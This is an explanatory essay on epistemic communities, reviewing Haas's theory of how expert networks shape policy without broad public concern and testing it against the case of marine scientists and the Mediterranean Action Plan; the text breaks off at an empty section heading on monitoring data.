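# How expert networks carry policy without broad public concern

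## What an epistemic community is and how it can move policy

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging claims and a policy aim. Officials turn to these experts when they do not understand a problem well enough to decide alone. Scholars of international relations developed the concept to explain agreements between governments whose interests seemed to differ, such as those to control Mediterranean pollution and protect the ozone layer.

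The term is older than those uses. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, traces it to the sociologist Burkart Holzner in 1968. The political scientist Ernst Haas brought the idea into international relations to understand groups of scientists, and his student John Ruggie broadened it in 1975 to cover people whose training or bureaucratic position had given them a common outlook. Most later work starts from the version developed by Ernst Haas's son, Peter. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, saw a gap in existing theory, which commonly presumed that a state knows its own interests and how best to pursue them. That presumption looks weak when officials face a problem they cannot observe for themselves, such as a suspected threat to the ozone layer. Officials who cannot tell what is happening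 can hardly know what they want, so whoever explains the problem to them helps define the national interest.

Governments had also been hiring more specialists. Haas counts 850 ministries in about 70 independent countries around 1950, and 2,500 in 140 countries by 1975. The United States federal government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983. This growth does not prove that the specialists shaped policy, and Haas concedes that earlier studies of science policy had found that scientists had only slight and passing influence.

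His account also leaves open how much the general public has to care. Experts and officials can settle a technical question between themselves, but someone has to bear the cost of an expensive measure, and pressure from voters or consumers may make politicians willing to impose it.

### The four shared elements

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy in that domain. Its members share four things, which can be illustrated by an invented group of hydrologists, toxicologists and physicians who worry about an industrial solvent in well water.

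*Principled beliefs* are the values that give members a reason to act. The invented group might hold that today's firms have no right to foul water that other people will have to drink. *Causal beliefs* concern what produces the problem and which actions would reduce it. The group might believe that the solvent leaks from workshops, travels through gravel to the wells and damages the liver, so banning it would prevent disease. Causal beliefs are useful to officials because they tie a possible policy to a desired outcome.

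*Shared notions of validity* are the criteria members use to weigh evidence. The group might accept ten years of well samples matched to hospital records but reject testimony from a single village. Haas stresses that a community sets these criteria internally. Outsiders may agree that the criteria exist without being able to apply them. Finally, a *common policy enterprise* is a set of practices that members direct at the problem because they believe it will improve human welfare. In this example, the enterprise is a campaign to phase out the solvent.

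Economists and engineers qualify as well as natural scientists, if society values their body of knowledge. A community is usually small, may be national or transnational, and need not hold formal meetings. To find its members, Haas suggests looking for names that recur on delegation lists, among people who write background reports and among those who brief diplomats. Researchers establish what members believe by reading their early publications, speeches and testimony. Where a field uses formal models, researchers can also check whether the members' key variables and equations agree.

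Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 articles, chapters and books that cited Haas's article, and reported that authors rarely identified a community by its four elements. They more often used the term as a metaphor for any experts who advise on policy. Many published claims about epistemic communities therefore show only that experts gave advice.

### What sets such a community apart from other groups

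Haas uses two grids to distinguish epistemic communities from similar groups. One crosses causal beliefs with principled beliefs. The other crosses the state of a group's knowledge with whether its members have common interests, by which he means a common policy enterprise.

| Group | Causal beliefs | Principled beliefs | Knowledge base | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Shared |
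| Discipline or profession | Shared | Not shared | Agreed | Not shared |
| Interest group or social movement | Not shared | Shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Coalition of government agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Legislators and single agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

Economists as a whole form a profession. They share methods and a good deal of knowledge, but no political project. A subgroup such as the Keynesians, who favour government spending to steady the economy, can be an epistemic community. Haas expects government agencies to work largely to preserve their missions and budgets, whereas members of an epistemic community may hold agency posts and still pursue their own aims.

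Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would respond to findings that undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, he argues, while an interest group would carry on. As a related example of professional restraint, he cites C. Everett Koop, the American surgeon general, who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. The criterion is clear but hard to apply, because it requires a case in which new findings undermined the experts' beliefs.

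Experts may not stand so far above ordinary politics. Dunlop cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union which found that left-right values and national context both affected the policies they preferred. The political scientist Ronald Krebs, whose objections Cross reviews, asks whether members might simply be pursuing their careers or the strategic interests of their own countries. Haas grants that social conditioning shapes all technical advice to some extent, but he denies that it shapes all advice in the same direction or that it cannot be corrected. He thinks its extent should be checked case by case against the intellectual history of the disciplines involved.

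### From uncertainty to institutionalisation

The causal chain starts with uncertainty. Officials lack adequate information about their situation, or the general knowledge needed to judge the likely results of different actions. They do not always notice this, and it often takes a crisis or other shock to break their habits. A shock can also leave leaders unsure which policies will keep them in power or who their allies are, so they cannot simply follow their interests, and standard procedures may stop working. In Haas's account, new ideas get an opening because both of these usual guides to behaviour fail at once.

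Officials in this position also need experts to explain the process behind the data, since a minister cannot tell from a table of concentrations in well water whether to act. Experts can explain cause and effect, trace how a measure in one field would disrupt another, help officials see where the state's interests lie, and draft policies. They also narrow the choice by ruling out options that, as they understand the problem, would not work. When officials in one country have accepted the experts' explanation, they may press it on other governments, so that several states come to have compatible goals.

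The last stage is institutionalisation, in which members take posts in ministries, regulatory bodies and international secretariats, and their views continue to shape policy after the alarm has passed. Organisations seldom reconsider past choices without a new crisis, so an established group tends to stay until events discredit its advice. Haas uses this to explain why cooperation can outlast the balance of power that first produced it.

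Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, explains that experts must spread their views, gain access to decision-makers and then convince them, and that the effort can fail at any of these steps. She adds that officials must also want advice, whether to solve an urgent problem, lend legitimacy to a decision or support a position they already hold. Without any of these motives, even a well-organised community can spend years promoting its views without influencing policy.

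Cross thinks Haas puts too much weight on crisis. She argues that uncertainty is nearly constant in international affairs, and that more of it need not give experts more influence. Experts also shape policy gradually, and the ones officials consult in an emergency may be those they already listened to. A researcher who looks only at the months after a disaster may therefore attribute to the disaster changes that experts began working toward years earlier.

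### Persuasion, posts and bargaining

Experts can affect a decision by changing what officials believe, by holding decision-making posts themselves, or by gathering enough allies to win. The evidence for each differs, and a single case may involve all three.

Comparing what officials say and write before and after they receive advice can reveal persuasion, but officials can also adopt advice without being convinced. Dunlop distinguishes five ways in which officials take up an expert view. They may update their beliefs to make better policy, come to see their interests differently through discussion, calculate that the advice serves them, want its authority as cover, or follow trusted advisers out of habit. In her research on growth hormones for livestock, European Commission officials at first dealt with their experts in a calculating way and later came to share more of the experts' outlook.

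Government posts give experts direct control over estimates, drafts and agendas. Cross points out that the common objection that those in power ignore outside experts is weaker when the experts work inside government. But officials also choose whom to appoint. Dunlop describes communities that governments assembled to work out how to reach a goal already set, including the Delors Committee, which prepared Europe's monetary union. An expert's presence in office is therefore weak evidence of influence unless the policy differs from what those who appointed the expert already wanted.

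In *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, from the same special issue, Sebenius (1992) argues that an epistemic community ultimately exercises its influence through bargaining, and complains that Haas's approach contains practically no theory of it. He treats the community as a natural coalition of "believers" whose main interest is to grow into a winning coalition, one large enough to secure its policy. The believers change the perceived zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that every necessary party thinks better than no deal. New information can widen that zone by making inaction look worse, and it can move the outcome within the zone towards what the experts prefer.

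If Sebenius is right, explaining a policy requires asking who joined the experts and what those allies wanted, as well as whether the experts agreed and whether ministers listened. Scientists may supply the reasons for a rule while an industry that stands to profit from it supplies the votes. A history drawn only from the scientists' papers would miss the industry's role.

### An invented example

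In the example of the invented solvent, officials estimate that it causes 20 million a year of harm through illness and lost work. A ban would remove 80 per cent of the harm, a benefit of 16 million a year, but would cost firms 40 million a year. The government refuses to ban it.

The experts then show that the wells carry the solvent much further than anyone had assumed, and they put the harm at 100 million. On that estimate, the same ban would save 80 million at a cost of 40 million. Officials don't have to accept the new estimate in full to favor the ban. If they move a fraction *w* of the way from their old estimate to the new one, they put the harm at 20 + 80*w* million. The ban is then worth its cost when 0.8 × (20 + 80*w*) exceeds 40, which happens once *w* passes 0.375 and their estimate passes 50 million. A better account of the harm is enough to justify the ban, even though nobody's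 values have changed and no voter has heard of the solvent.

The same advice can fail in two ways. If the experts have no access to officials, *w* stays at zero and officials keep using the 20 million figure, however good the research is. If the ban costs 120 million, access does not help, because even officials who fully accept the report see a benefit of only 80 million.

A government post gives an expert direct access to policymaking. A hydrologist who heads the water agency, for example, writes the official estimate herself. Bargaining can reduce a policy's cost. Suppose the experts and a maker of substitute chemicals propose a ten-year phase-out, which lets firms replace their machines as they wear out and lowers the yearly cost to 70 million. The ban now passes because it costs less, although the estimate of harm is the same.

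Real governments add up costs and benefits less neatly than this, and they weigh the losses of organised groups more heavily than those of scattered ones. The arithmetic still shows where the theory has difficulty. Expert belief can close a gap that comes from ignorance, but not, by itself, one that remains when everyone is well informed.

### Public salience

Public salience is how much the general public notices an issue and cares about it. People may have heard of a problem without caring about it.

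Researchers measure salience in several ways, all imperfect. Polls that ask an open question, such as what the country's most important problem is, pick up only issues already on people's minds. Polls that name an issue and ask how worried people are usually find some worry, even about matters respondents had not thought about before. Counts of news stories are available for periods without polls, but they reflect what editors chose to print. Votes for a party that campaigns on the issue, or a fall in sales of a suspect product, are stronger evidence because they show that people acted. A claim that the public cared is safest when several of these measures agree and they changed before the policy decision.

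Haas's theory needs officials who are concerned about a problem, but a minister may worry about a report that no newspaper has mentioned. The theory also allows for brief news coverage. Haas writes that scientific findings may themselves create the shock when they reach the news, alerting the public and policymakers at once and pressing policymakers to act. A week of headlines before a treaty is therefore consistent with his account. Lasting public concern that made inaction politically damaging would count against an explanation by expertise alone. In the invented case with the 120 million ban, that would be public anger that mattered more to ministers than the missing 40 million.

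Salience can also harm the experts. Haas cites earlier research which found that contacts between officials of different governments weakened as issues became more salient and entered high politics, the matters that heads of government keep for themselves. He also concludes from John Ikenberry's study of postwar economic planning, in the same special issue, that experts could agree only in areas away from the political whirl. A short alarm may therefore give experts access to policymakers, but prolonged public attention may bring in rivals with a better claim to speak for voters. Low salience carries its own risk, since organised business tends to prevail when the public is not watching, as the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in his account of quiet politics.

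### Conditions for influence

Cross condensed the political scientist Anthony Zito's summary of several 1990s studies into a list of circumstances in which experts are more persuasive. It helps if the problem is new or complex, or if decision-makers are unhappy with past policy. Experts also do better when they can reach all the top decision-makers they need and can anticipate what other actors will do, when they shape the terms of the first debate instead of the final decision, and when they work in the technocratic phase of policymaking and leave broad political beliefs alone. They have an advantage if they share high professional norms and status, and if their rivals are less united or less sure of their aims. Experts are also more persuasive when they have respected quantitative data, when the subject is a natural system instead of a social one, and when their goals fit the norms of existing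 institutions.

The list gathers hypotheses and findings from separate studies, some of which used other theories. It does not show which conditions are necessary or how far one can make up for the lack of another. Cross argues that diplomats, judges and military officers can be just as persuasive as natural scientists. She also expects persuasion to be harder where changing policy is expensive, which fits the solvent example.

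Accounts of the literature differ on whether political salience helps experts. Cross credits Claudio Radaelli, a scholar of European Union policy, with the view that experts are more persuasive when an issue is both uncertain and politically salient. Löblová, summarising much the same literature, instead emphasises that experts are more likely to succeed when an issue is technocratic than when it is politicised.

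Radaelli's writing suggests why both could be true. In *Idee e conoscenza nelle politiche pubbliche europee*, Radaelli (1999) argues that radical uncertainty, as in some environmental choices or genetic engineering, turns policymaking partly into puzzle-solving, which gives expert communities a political role. Rules that aim at efficiency suit negotiation among experts, while questions of who gains and who loses arouse politicians, parties and public opinion. *The Public Policy of the European Union* (Radaelli, 1999), his English paper of the same year, concludes that politicisation was counterbalancing the power of expertise in the Union. Salience may raise the demand for experts while reducing their control over what happens to their advice. "Politically salient" can also mean salient to politicians, which tells us little about the public.

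Policymakers may also want experts on a prominent issue for reasons other than learning. One plausible reason is that expert backing makes a contested decision look objective and makes it less political. Van Ballaert therefore proposed that the European Commission would be more likely to set up an expert group on a salient policy, but data on Commission proposals showed no significant relation between a proposal's salience and the presence of an expert group.

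Cross adds an argument that communities vary in strength, and that those with more internal cohesion tend to persuade more. She would measure cohesion by how selective and demanding the members' recruitment and training are, how often and how well they meet, how far they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. A community does not have to reach a minimum on any of these measures, and it can be weak on one but strong on the others. She draws her examples from European diplomacy. She reports that senior military officials in the European Union sometimes stay away from a meeting when their governments have given them firm instructions that break with the group's consensus, and send deputies to read the instructions out.

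These officials put their standing with colleagues above a chance to argue their governments' case. It is harder to establish whether cohesion brings influence, because a group that keeps winning also has good reasons to stay together. A researcher would need to measure cohesion before the decision and include groups that lost. It is also unclear how much unity helps experts when a measure is expensive and its opponents are just as united.

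### Testing a claim of influence

Haas recommends a laborious method. The researcher identifies the community's members, establishes their beliefs, follows their activities and shows their effect on decision-makers at several points in time. The researcher then names the credible alternatives that the experts' influence closed off and considers what else could explain the decision. This link-by-link reconstruction of events is called process tracing. It often uses a counterfactual, a reasoned judgement of what officials would have done without the advice.

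Comparison helps test whether an epistemic community influenced policy. Haas calls for comparing countries and organisations where the community was active with others where it was not, and for comparing periods before, during and after its activity. Each comparison has a weakness on its own. Governments that welcome experts may have favoured the policy anyway, so a difference between countries can exaggerate the experts' influence. A change over time may come from the shock that brought the experts in. Combining the two is better because, if the same disaster struck a dozen countries and policy then moved further in those with active experts than in the rest, the disaster alone cannot explain the difference. Researchers still need to check where each government stood beforehand.

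To learn whether experts can change policy without public concern, researchers must also compare cases by how much the public cared about the issue. The most informative cases are those in which experts had access to policymakers and the public took no interest, whether or not policy changed. Successes that followed both expert advice and public alarm are the easiest to find, but they give little evidence of whether the advice would have been enough on its own.

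Dunlop warns against setting too high a standard for expert influence. A coordinated international policy is the most that experts can hope to achieve, and they will usually affect policy indirectly, through what officials learn. The effect may also come after the experts are no longer involved, so a study that ends at the first vote can miss it.

Agreement among experts can have large effects on policy whether or not the experts are right. Haas deliberately sets aside the question of whether they are, and treats the knowledge a community supplies as accepted belief, which may turn out to be false. Cross recalls that governments could adopt international sanitary rules against cholera only in the late nineteenth century, when scientists stopped disputing whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease and correctly agreed on the microbe. By contrast, Jeremy Youde's research on South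 Africa, which Dunlop discusses, found a "counter-epistemic community" that offered the government a fundamentally different understanding of AIDS and radically different policies.

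## How marine scientists changed Mediterranean pollution policy

Haas developed much of the theory from the Mediterranean case before he stated it generally. In February 1975 the Mediterranean governments, several of them enemies, agreed on the Mediterranean Action Plan (Med Plan), a joint programme against pollution. Some later introduced controls on sewage and industrial waste that they would have refused to discuss a few years earlier. In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), which draws on more than ninety interviews, Haas gives marine scientists much of the credit.

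Haas frames his claim in terms of a regime, meaning the principles, norms, rules and procedures that states accept in one area of international relations. Scholars had paid little systematic attention to why governments comply with regimes after joining them. Haas argues that the Mediterranean regime strengthened a group of experts inside several countries, who then steered their governments towards new aims and pressed for broader rules. Governments signed the first agreements before the scientists had much power, so his argument is mainly about what happened afterwards, when many of the same governments accepted a far more expensive treaty and began to carry it out.

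### Rival governments and a large bill

The Mediterranean was an unpromising place for a joint clean-up. A treaty for the whole sea needed the support of governments that had recently been in conflict. Israel and its neighbours had fought a war in October 1973, and Turkey had landed troops in Cyprus in the summer of 1974. Haas reports an estimate that controlling the pollution would cost $10 to 15 billion. The factories and towns that would have to pay could also organise more easily than the bathers and fishermen who would benefit.

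Governments in poorer countries feared that environmental protection would hold back their own development. Algeria, which had petrochemical and fertiliser plants along its coast, was openly hostile to limits. Haas argues that in the early 1970s many officials from poor countries objected far more strongly to negotiating with an exploitative North than to a polluted sea. He cites this hostility to dispute the view of Arthur Stein, a theorist of international cooperation who had suggested that states comply with agreements because they all want to avoid the same bad outcome.

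Governments also knew very little about the problem. In *Environment*, a later survey chapter, Haas says Mediterranean officials did not know which pollutants their countries released, how concentrated these were in the sea, how they affected human health or what anyone could do about them. Haas's causal chain begins with this uncertainty.

Diplomats had earlier treaties to copy. *The Mediterranean Protection Between Environment and Politics* (Borzoni, 2024) traces these from the London Convention of 1954, which restricted oil discharges near coasts, through the dumping conventions of 1972, to the Paris and Helsinki conventions of 1974, which dealt mainly with pollution from land in the north-east Atlantic and the Baltic. The Mediterranean was the obvious next sea, and governments would probably have reached some agreement there whoever advised them. But the precedents do not explain why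 Algeria changed its mind, or why some countries did more than others to carry out the agreement.

### What UNEP offered the scientists

The United Nations Environment Programme, or UNEP, was less than two years old when its governing council took up the Mediterranean in 1974. It could not give governments orders, and it had little money for the size of the problem. EBSCO's *Mediterranean Nations Sign Antipollution Pact* puts UNEP's 1975 allocation to the plan at more than $7 million, against an expected $375,000 from the Mediterranean governments. UNEP's allocation was less than a thousandth of the lowest estimate for cleaning up the sea and would not have built many sewage works, but it paid for a lot of work in marine laboratories.

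UNEP's staff began by defining the problem broadly. The Barcelona Convention of 1976 defines pollution as any substance or energy that people put into the sea, directly or indirectly, with effects such as harm to living resources, hazards to human health, hindrance to fishing and other activities at sea, poorer water quality or loss of amenity. Under this definition, a fisheries biologist, a physician worried about bathing water, a chemist measuring mercury and an engineer designing an outfall could all regard themselves as working on the same problem. The narrower definitions used in some disciplines would have excluded some of them. Haas thinks this breadth helped hold the coalition together.

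UNEP also paid for research, supplied instruments and trained people to use them. It invited scientists as individuals rather than as government delegates, so an Israeli chemist and an Egyptian biologist could compare measurements without speaking for their states. Other international organisations joined in. Seven United Nations bodies, including the Food and Agriculture Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, put their names to a 1984 survey of pollutants reaching the sea from land.

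This help mattered most in the poorer countries because, as Haas writes in his later chapter, many developing countries distrust foreign technical advice and listen only to scientists at home. A minister in Algiers could dismiss a French report on Algerian harbours, but would have found it harder to dismiss the same findings from an Algerian. The notes to *Do regimes matter?* cite several studies by Ali Bakalem of industrial pollution on Algeria's western coast. One of them appeared in the proceedings of a 1980 workshop in Cagliari that UNEP ran with two other organisations. Without such support, Algeria would have had fewer experts of its own to consult.

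Haas calls the people in this network ecologists, and stresses that they agreed on specific models of how the sea works, not just on a general faith in scientific method. They thought of the sea as a system that could break down only a limited amount of each kind of waste. They therefore wanted governments to limit emissions of each substance to levels the water could tolerate, without insisting on zero. They also thought that treating waste at the end of a pipe was not enough, and wanted governments to plan where people and industry settled along the coast.

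### A convention and four protocols

Sixteen coastal states adopted the Med Plan in Barcelona on 4 February 1975 and asked UNEP to help prepare a treaty. They adopted the Barcelona Convention a year later. According to UNEP, it was open for signature on 16 February 1976 and came into force on 12 February 1978. The convention contains general duties, and states take on more specific ones by joining separate protocols. Governments adopted two protocols with the convention, one on dumping waste from ships and aircraft and one on cooperation in emergencies such as oil spills. They added a protocol on pollution from land-based sources in May 1980 and another on specially protected areas in April 1982.

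The 1976 protocols did not cover waste that factories and towns discharged from the shore. A 1980 protocol extended the rules to this waste and to pollution from rivers. In the text, which the University of Oregon's treaty database lists as *Protocol for the Protection of the Mediterranean Sea Against Pollution*, governments agreed to eliminate pollution by the most dangerous substances, including mercury, cadmium and organohalogens, the class of compounds that includes DDT. For a longer list of less harmful substances, such as zinc, copper and some detergents, they agreed to "strictly limit" pollution and to require a permit for each discharge.

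The text reflects the ecologists' way of thinking. The drafters chose the most dangerous substances mainly for their toxicity, persistence and tendency to build up in living things. An official deciding on a permit has to consider how much the waste will dilute at the point of release, where currents and winds will carry it, and how much the receiving water can take without harm. This is weaker evidence of Mediterranean scientists' influence than it looks, because the Paris Convention of 1974 had already sorted substances into similar lists for the Atlantic, and copying those would have produced much the same annexes.

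In Sebenius's terms, the scientists' view of the sea also left room for a deal. Common standards had to take account of each country's economic capacity and need for development, along with "the real absorptive capacity of the marine environment". A government that wanted to industrialise could accept a rule that let it use some of that capacity, but it would have had much more trouble with a ban on all discharges, which the ecologists did not think necessary.

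The protocol needed six parties to come into force. UNEP's ratification table shows that Tunisia, France, Monaco and Turkey had joined by February 1983. Algeria joined on 2 May and Egypt on 18 May, and the protocol took effect thirty days later. Neither of these last two countries had signed in 1980, and Haas thinks they are where scientists did most to reverse policy.

### Where scientists held office and where they did not

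Haas's most striking case is Algeria, which signed nothing in 1976. Its position changed after Algerian marine scientists gained a place in the government, and the treaty record is consistent with a reversal. According to UNEP, Algeria acceded to the convention in February 1981 and to the first two protocols the following month. It joined the protocol on land-based sources in 1983 and the one on protected areas in 1985.

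According to Haas, Egypt's policy also changed once scientists held positions in the government. The change was less sharp than Algeria's. Part of his evidence came from interviews with American aid officials in Alexandria in January 1983. *Protocol for the Prevention of Pollution of the Mediterranean Sea by Dumping*, an entry in the environmental law database Ecolex, shows that Egypt signed the dumping protocol on the day it opened and ratified it in August 1978, before Egyptian scientists had gained their government posts. Egypt was therefore willing to join a cheap agreement without them, so evidence of their influence has to come from its later decisions on the expensive protocol and on measures at home.

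France had many marine scientists and an environment ministry, but its foreign ministry kept control of the positions French delegates took on the treaties. Scientists could advise on substance but could not decide what France would accept. Italy also had many scientists, but it had no full environment ministry until 1986, so the scientists had no obvious office to work from. Haas found less change in Libya, Morocco and Tunisia, which had weak institutions or few scientists.

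UNEP's dates offer a rough check on this ranking.

| Country | Position of scientists, according to Haas | Joined the land-based sources protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Weak institutions or few scientists | October 1981 |
| France | Foreign ministry controlled treaty positions | July 1982 |
| Algeria | Scientists gained a place in government | May 1983 |
| Egypt | Scientists gained a place in government | May 1983 |
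| Italy | Many scientists, no full environment ministry until 1986 | July 1985 |
| Morocco | Weak institutions or few scientists | February 1987 |
| Libya | Weak institutions or few scientists | June 1989 |

The order would fit Haas's argument fairly well without Tunisia, which joined before anyone else. Tunisia was also ahead of Morocco on other agreements. RAC/SPA's *Signatures and Ratifications of the Barcelona Convention and the SPA/BD protocol* (2010), a list kept by the plan's centre for protected areas, shows that Tunisia ratified the convention in 1977, two and a half years before Morocco, and the protected areas protocol in 1983, seven years before Morocco. Some countries outside the table don't fit the argument either. Greece joined the land-based sources protocol only in 1987, and Israel, whose scientific establishment was far larger than Tunisia's, only in 1991. Haas's remark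 that every coastal state except Albania had ratified is wrong for this protocol, since Israel, Syria and Lebanon had not joined it when his article appeared.

He could fairly reply that ratifying a treaty is easy and that what matters is carrying it out. A government with no means of enforcing a protocol may even ratify it sooner, because it expects to change nothing. But what each country did is hard to measure. Haas notes that UNEP published water quality data only for whole regions of the sea, to avoid embarrassing individual states, so nobody could use the data to check whether Algerian waters had improved more than Libyan ones.

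That left laws, budgets, treatment works and new agencies as evidence of compliance. Haas acknowledges in his later chapter that analysts often have to make do with such signs. But if a researcher counts a new environmental agency as compliance, and the scientists working in it as the cause of compliance, the cause and the effect are partly the same thing. Spending on treatment works is a better measure, because a government can appoint scientists and still refuse to pay for treatment works.

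Haas judged the condition of the sea as a whole against the economic growth around it. From 1973 to 1984, industry grew by between 1.4 per cent a year in France and 10.3 per cent in Egypt, and the region's tourist receipts rose every year. At Egypt's rate, output nearly triples in eleven years, so if discharges had held steady, each unit of output would have produced about a third as much pollution as before. By this reasoning, a sea that had stopped getting worse counted as an achievement, though later researchers have doubted how much the Med Plan did for water quality.

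### Why industry hardly resisted

Firms would have to pay for much of the clean-up, yet they put up little resistance while governments were drafting the protocol, partly because many of them were not paying attention. The protocol opened for signature in May 1980, but silicone makers did not ask until 1981 for organosilicon compounds to be taken off the list of substances that governments had to limit. Their request failed.

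Politicians also could not tell which business groups would support or oppose pollution control. Haas argues that they therefore took political gambles they would probably have avoided if they had foreseen how strongly industry would object. This uncertainty helped the scientists for reasons unrelated to the quality of their advice. The tourist trade, the exception to the general quiet, vigorously opposed any public admission that the sea was a risk, even though it had more to gain than most from clean water.

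The protocol gave firms little to be alarmed about at first, because it set no emission limits in 1980. The parties were to agree on standards and timetables later, by a two-thirds majority, and had to consider how easily existing plants could adapt. A government that could not accept a measure only had to inform the others what it intended to do instead. Factory owners could not have worked out from the 1980 text whether the protocol would cost them anything, or how much.

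Haas does not mention that in September 1987 the parties deleted organosilicon compounds from the list after all, six years after the silicone makers had asked them to. The decision, held in the University of Oregon's database as *Amendment to Annex II of the Protocol* (1987), cites recent scientific evidence on the compounds' toxicity and persistence and adds that other entries on the list would cover any controls that became necessary. The European Economic Community entered a reservation. The scientists may have concluded that silicones were fairly harmless and revised the rule by their own standards. The industry may also have kept pressing. Either way, the outcome fits Culpepper's expectation about quiet politics better than the failed request does, because business lost when it was as inattentive as the public and did better once it was paying attention.

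### How much the public cared

Haas looked for signs of public environmental concern in France, Greece and Israel and found few. Such concern could have led governments to comply with a pollution treaty to please voters, and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart had argued that prosperous publics were coming to value more than material comfort. For France, Haas consulted an index of periodicals covering 1973 to 1975 and a study of the ecology movement's political ideas. For Greece he used a compilation of opinion surveys taken in Athens, and for Israel a 1979 article that reported only four small environmental groups in the country.

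None of these measures is strong alone. The French index stops in 1975, before there was a treaty to comply with. Surveys of Athenians do not cover the islands or the fishing ports. A count of organisations can miss people who care but have not joined one. The measures do agree, however, and all three countries were democracies where a concerned public could have made itself heard.

There is good evidence against him on the French side. From 1972 the Italian chemical company Montedison shipped waste from a titanium plant at Scarlino, in Tuscany, and dumped it in the sea between Italy and Corsica. At the trial of the company's managers in Livorno, reported in The Press (*Pollution prosecution*, 1974), prosecutors said that 2,400 tons of this "red mud" had gone into the sea every day until the authorities seized the two ships in September 1973. A fishermen's representative testified that catches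 off northern Corsica had dropped by 47 tons in 1972–73. There were violent demonstrations in Corsica, and a bomb damaged one of the ships. The court gave Montedison's chairman and four other executives suspended sentences, and the company had to stop all dumping at sea by the end of 1975.

The red mud dispute happened in the two years before the Med Plan, and dumping from ships was the subject of one of the first protocols. At least one French or Italian minister probably made the connection. But the anger was largely Corsican and came from people defending their livelihood against one company. This fits Haas's description elsewhere of public opinion on the environment as focused on particular matters, such as where to put a factory, with very little interest in problems that cross borders. The dispute may help explain why France and Italy were ready to control dumping in 1976, but it explains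 much less about the land-based sources protocol and doesn't explain Algeria's policy at all.

In Algeria, zinc killed shellfish at Ghazaouet in 1975, waste from pulp and paper making killed fish at Mostaganem in 1976, and more fish died near the fertiliser and petrochemical plants at Annaba, Arzew and Skikda. Haas records that these events, discoloured water and tar on the beaches alarmed people living on the coast. There was therefore public concern in the country where he gives scientists the most credit. It was again local, and in a one-party state those people could not vote against the government. But it gave officials a reason to want an explanation, and Algerian biologists were available to supply one.

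The public may also have mattered indirectly. Haas attributes UNEP's independence from its member states partly to widespread popular concern about the environment when it was created in 1972. The same chapter describes concern in Europe as very modest until the late 1980s, so perhaps the concern of 1972 was widespread but not strong. If it did help give UNEP its freedom of action, then this earlier public attention indirectly helped the scientists UNEP funded, even though few people followed their work.

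### Coercion and foresight

France does not appear to have forced the Med Plan on weaker states, although it was the state best placed to do so, as the leading economic and scientific power on the Mediterranean. Algeria depended on French trade, while Algerian trade made up less than 1 per cent of France's total. But Haas found that Algeria's dependence shrank over the period he compared, as France's share of its imports fell from 32 to 23 per cent and France's share of its exports fell from 22 to 13.4 per cent. Algeria became more cooperative as France lost this leverage. The content of the protocol does not look like a French demand either, since it covers rivers, including the Rhône, which drains much of industrial France and is among the largest rivers that reach the sea.

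The European Community was another possible source of pressure, besides France. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1981)780* (1981), available from EU Monitor, the European Commission reported that it had taken part in negotiating the land-based sources protocol in 1978 and 1979, had consulted the member states regularly and had signed alongside France, Greece and Italy. Any explanation of policy in those three countries has to separate the influence of marine scientists from that of the Community. The scientists' influence is easier to isolate in Algeria and Egypt, where the Community had no authority.

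Algeria's record counts against another explanation, that governments simply worked out that a cleaner sea was in their interest. In May 1972 the Food and Agriculture Organization sent a mission to advise the Algerian authorities on marine pollution, and a consultant to the United Nations Development Programme described the harbours as "evil smelling places", with gas and oil bubbling up in parts. The Algerian government almost certainly knew that something was wrong, yet it remained hostile to environmental limits for years afterwards. It had foreign advice in 1972, but it lacked people of its own who could say what the oil meant for fishing and health and who were in a position to act on the answer.

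### Posts or persuasion

Haas concludes that scientists changed policy mainly by holding government posts, and much less by persuading the officials already there. This affects what he can mean when he says a government learned. He borrows a distinction from the organisation theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön between finding new means to an old end and adopting a new end. Algeria seems to have adopted a new end. A government can do that because its officials change their minds or because new people replace them, and Haas thinks the newcomers mattered more.

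The comparison between Italy and Algeria best supports his argument. Italy had many more marine scientists, all free to publish, advise and complain. If good arguments had been enough, Italy should have changed its policy early. Algeria had few marine scientists, and its policy changed when some of them joined the government.

But these countries differ in many other ways. Italy had a powerful chemical industry and short-lived coalition governments, and either could have slowed it down. Algeria's rulers could change policy as soon as a handful of people agreed. Someone also had to appoint the Algerian scientists to government posts, perhaps because ministers had already decided to act on pollution. If scientists outside the government had persuaded those ministers to act, the persuasion came before the appointments.

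Haas's account of UNEP partly answers the question, since foreign money and training had made these scientists useful before their governments turned to them. Settling it would take evidence from each country of what ministers intended before they made the appointments. Interviews are not ideal for this, because scientists and UNEP staff have some reason to remember their own part in a success as decisive, and ministers have some reason to remember having always cared about the sea. The country comparison is good evidence that scientists with a position in government got more done than those without one. It is less convincing on whether they had to be in office to start the change or only to keep it going.

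The Mediterranean was also a fairly easy test for a theory of expert influence. Haas calls marine pollution a "most expected case" for such a theory because the subject is so technical. Officials knew little about it, most voters were paying attention to other issues, and business was slow to see what was at stake. The theory's success under these conditions is weaker evidence for it than failure would have been against it, because it could still fail where ministers already know what they want or those who stand to lose organise quickly.

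One of Haas's comparisons, with acid rain in North America, suggests that even a senior government post may give little influence over a policy if another office makes the decision. Haas writes that American ecologists had no access to the decision-making, and that in 1983 the White House ignored proposals for a treaty with Canada from William Ruckelshaus, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency. Ruckelshaus held the most senior environmental job in the American government, but the White House decided whether to pursue a treaty, much as the foreign ministry decided France's treaty positions.

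## Later tests of the Mediterranean account

Haas's evidence stopped in the late 1980s and mostly concerned laws, ministries and spending. It did not show whether the sea became cleaner, or whether scientists kept guiding the Med Plan once it had a secretariat and routine procedures. The second question matters to his theory because he expected the experts' views to stay in force once they were institutionalised. Researchers who re-examined the plan over the next twenty years were less impressed than he had been.

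### What the monitoring data could show

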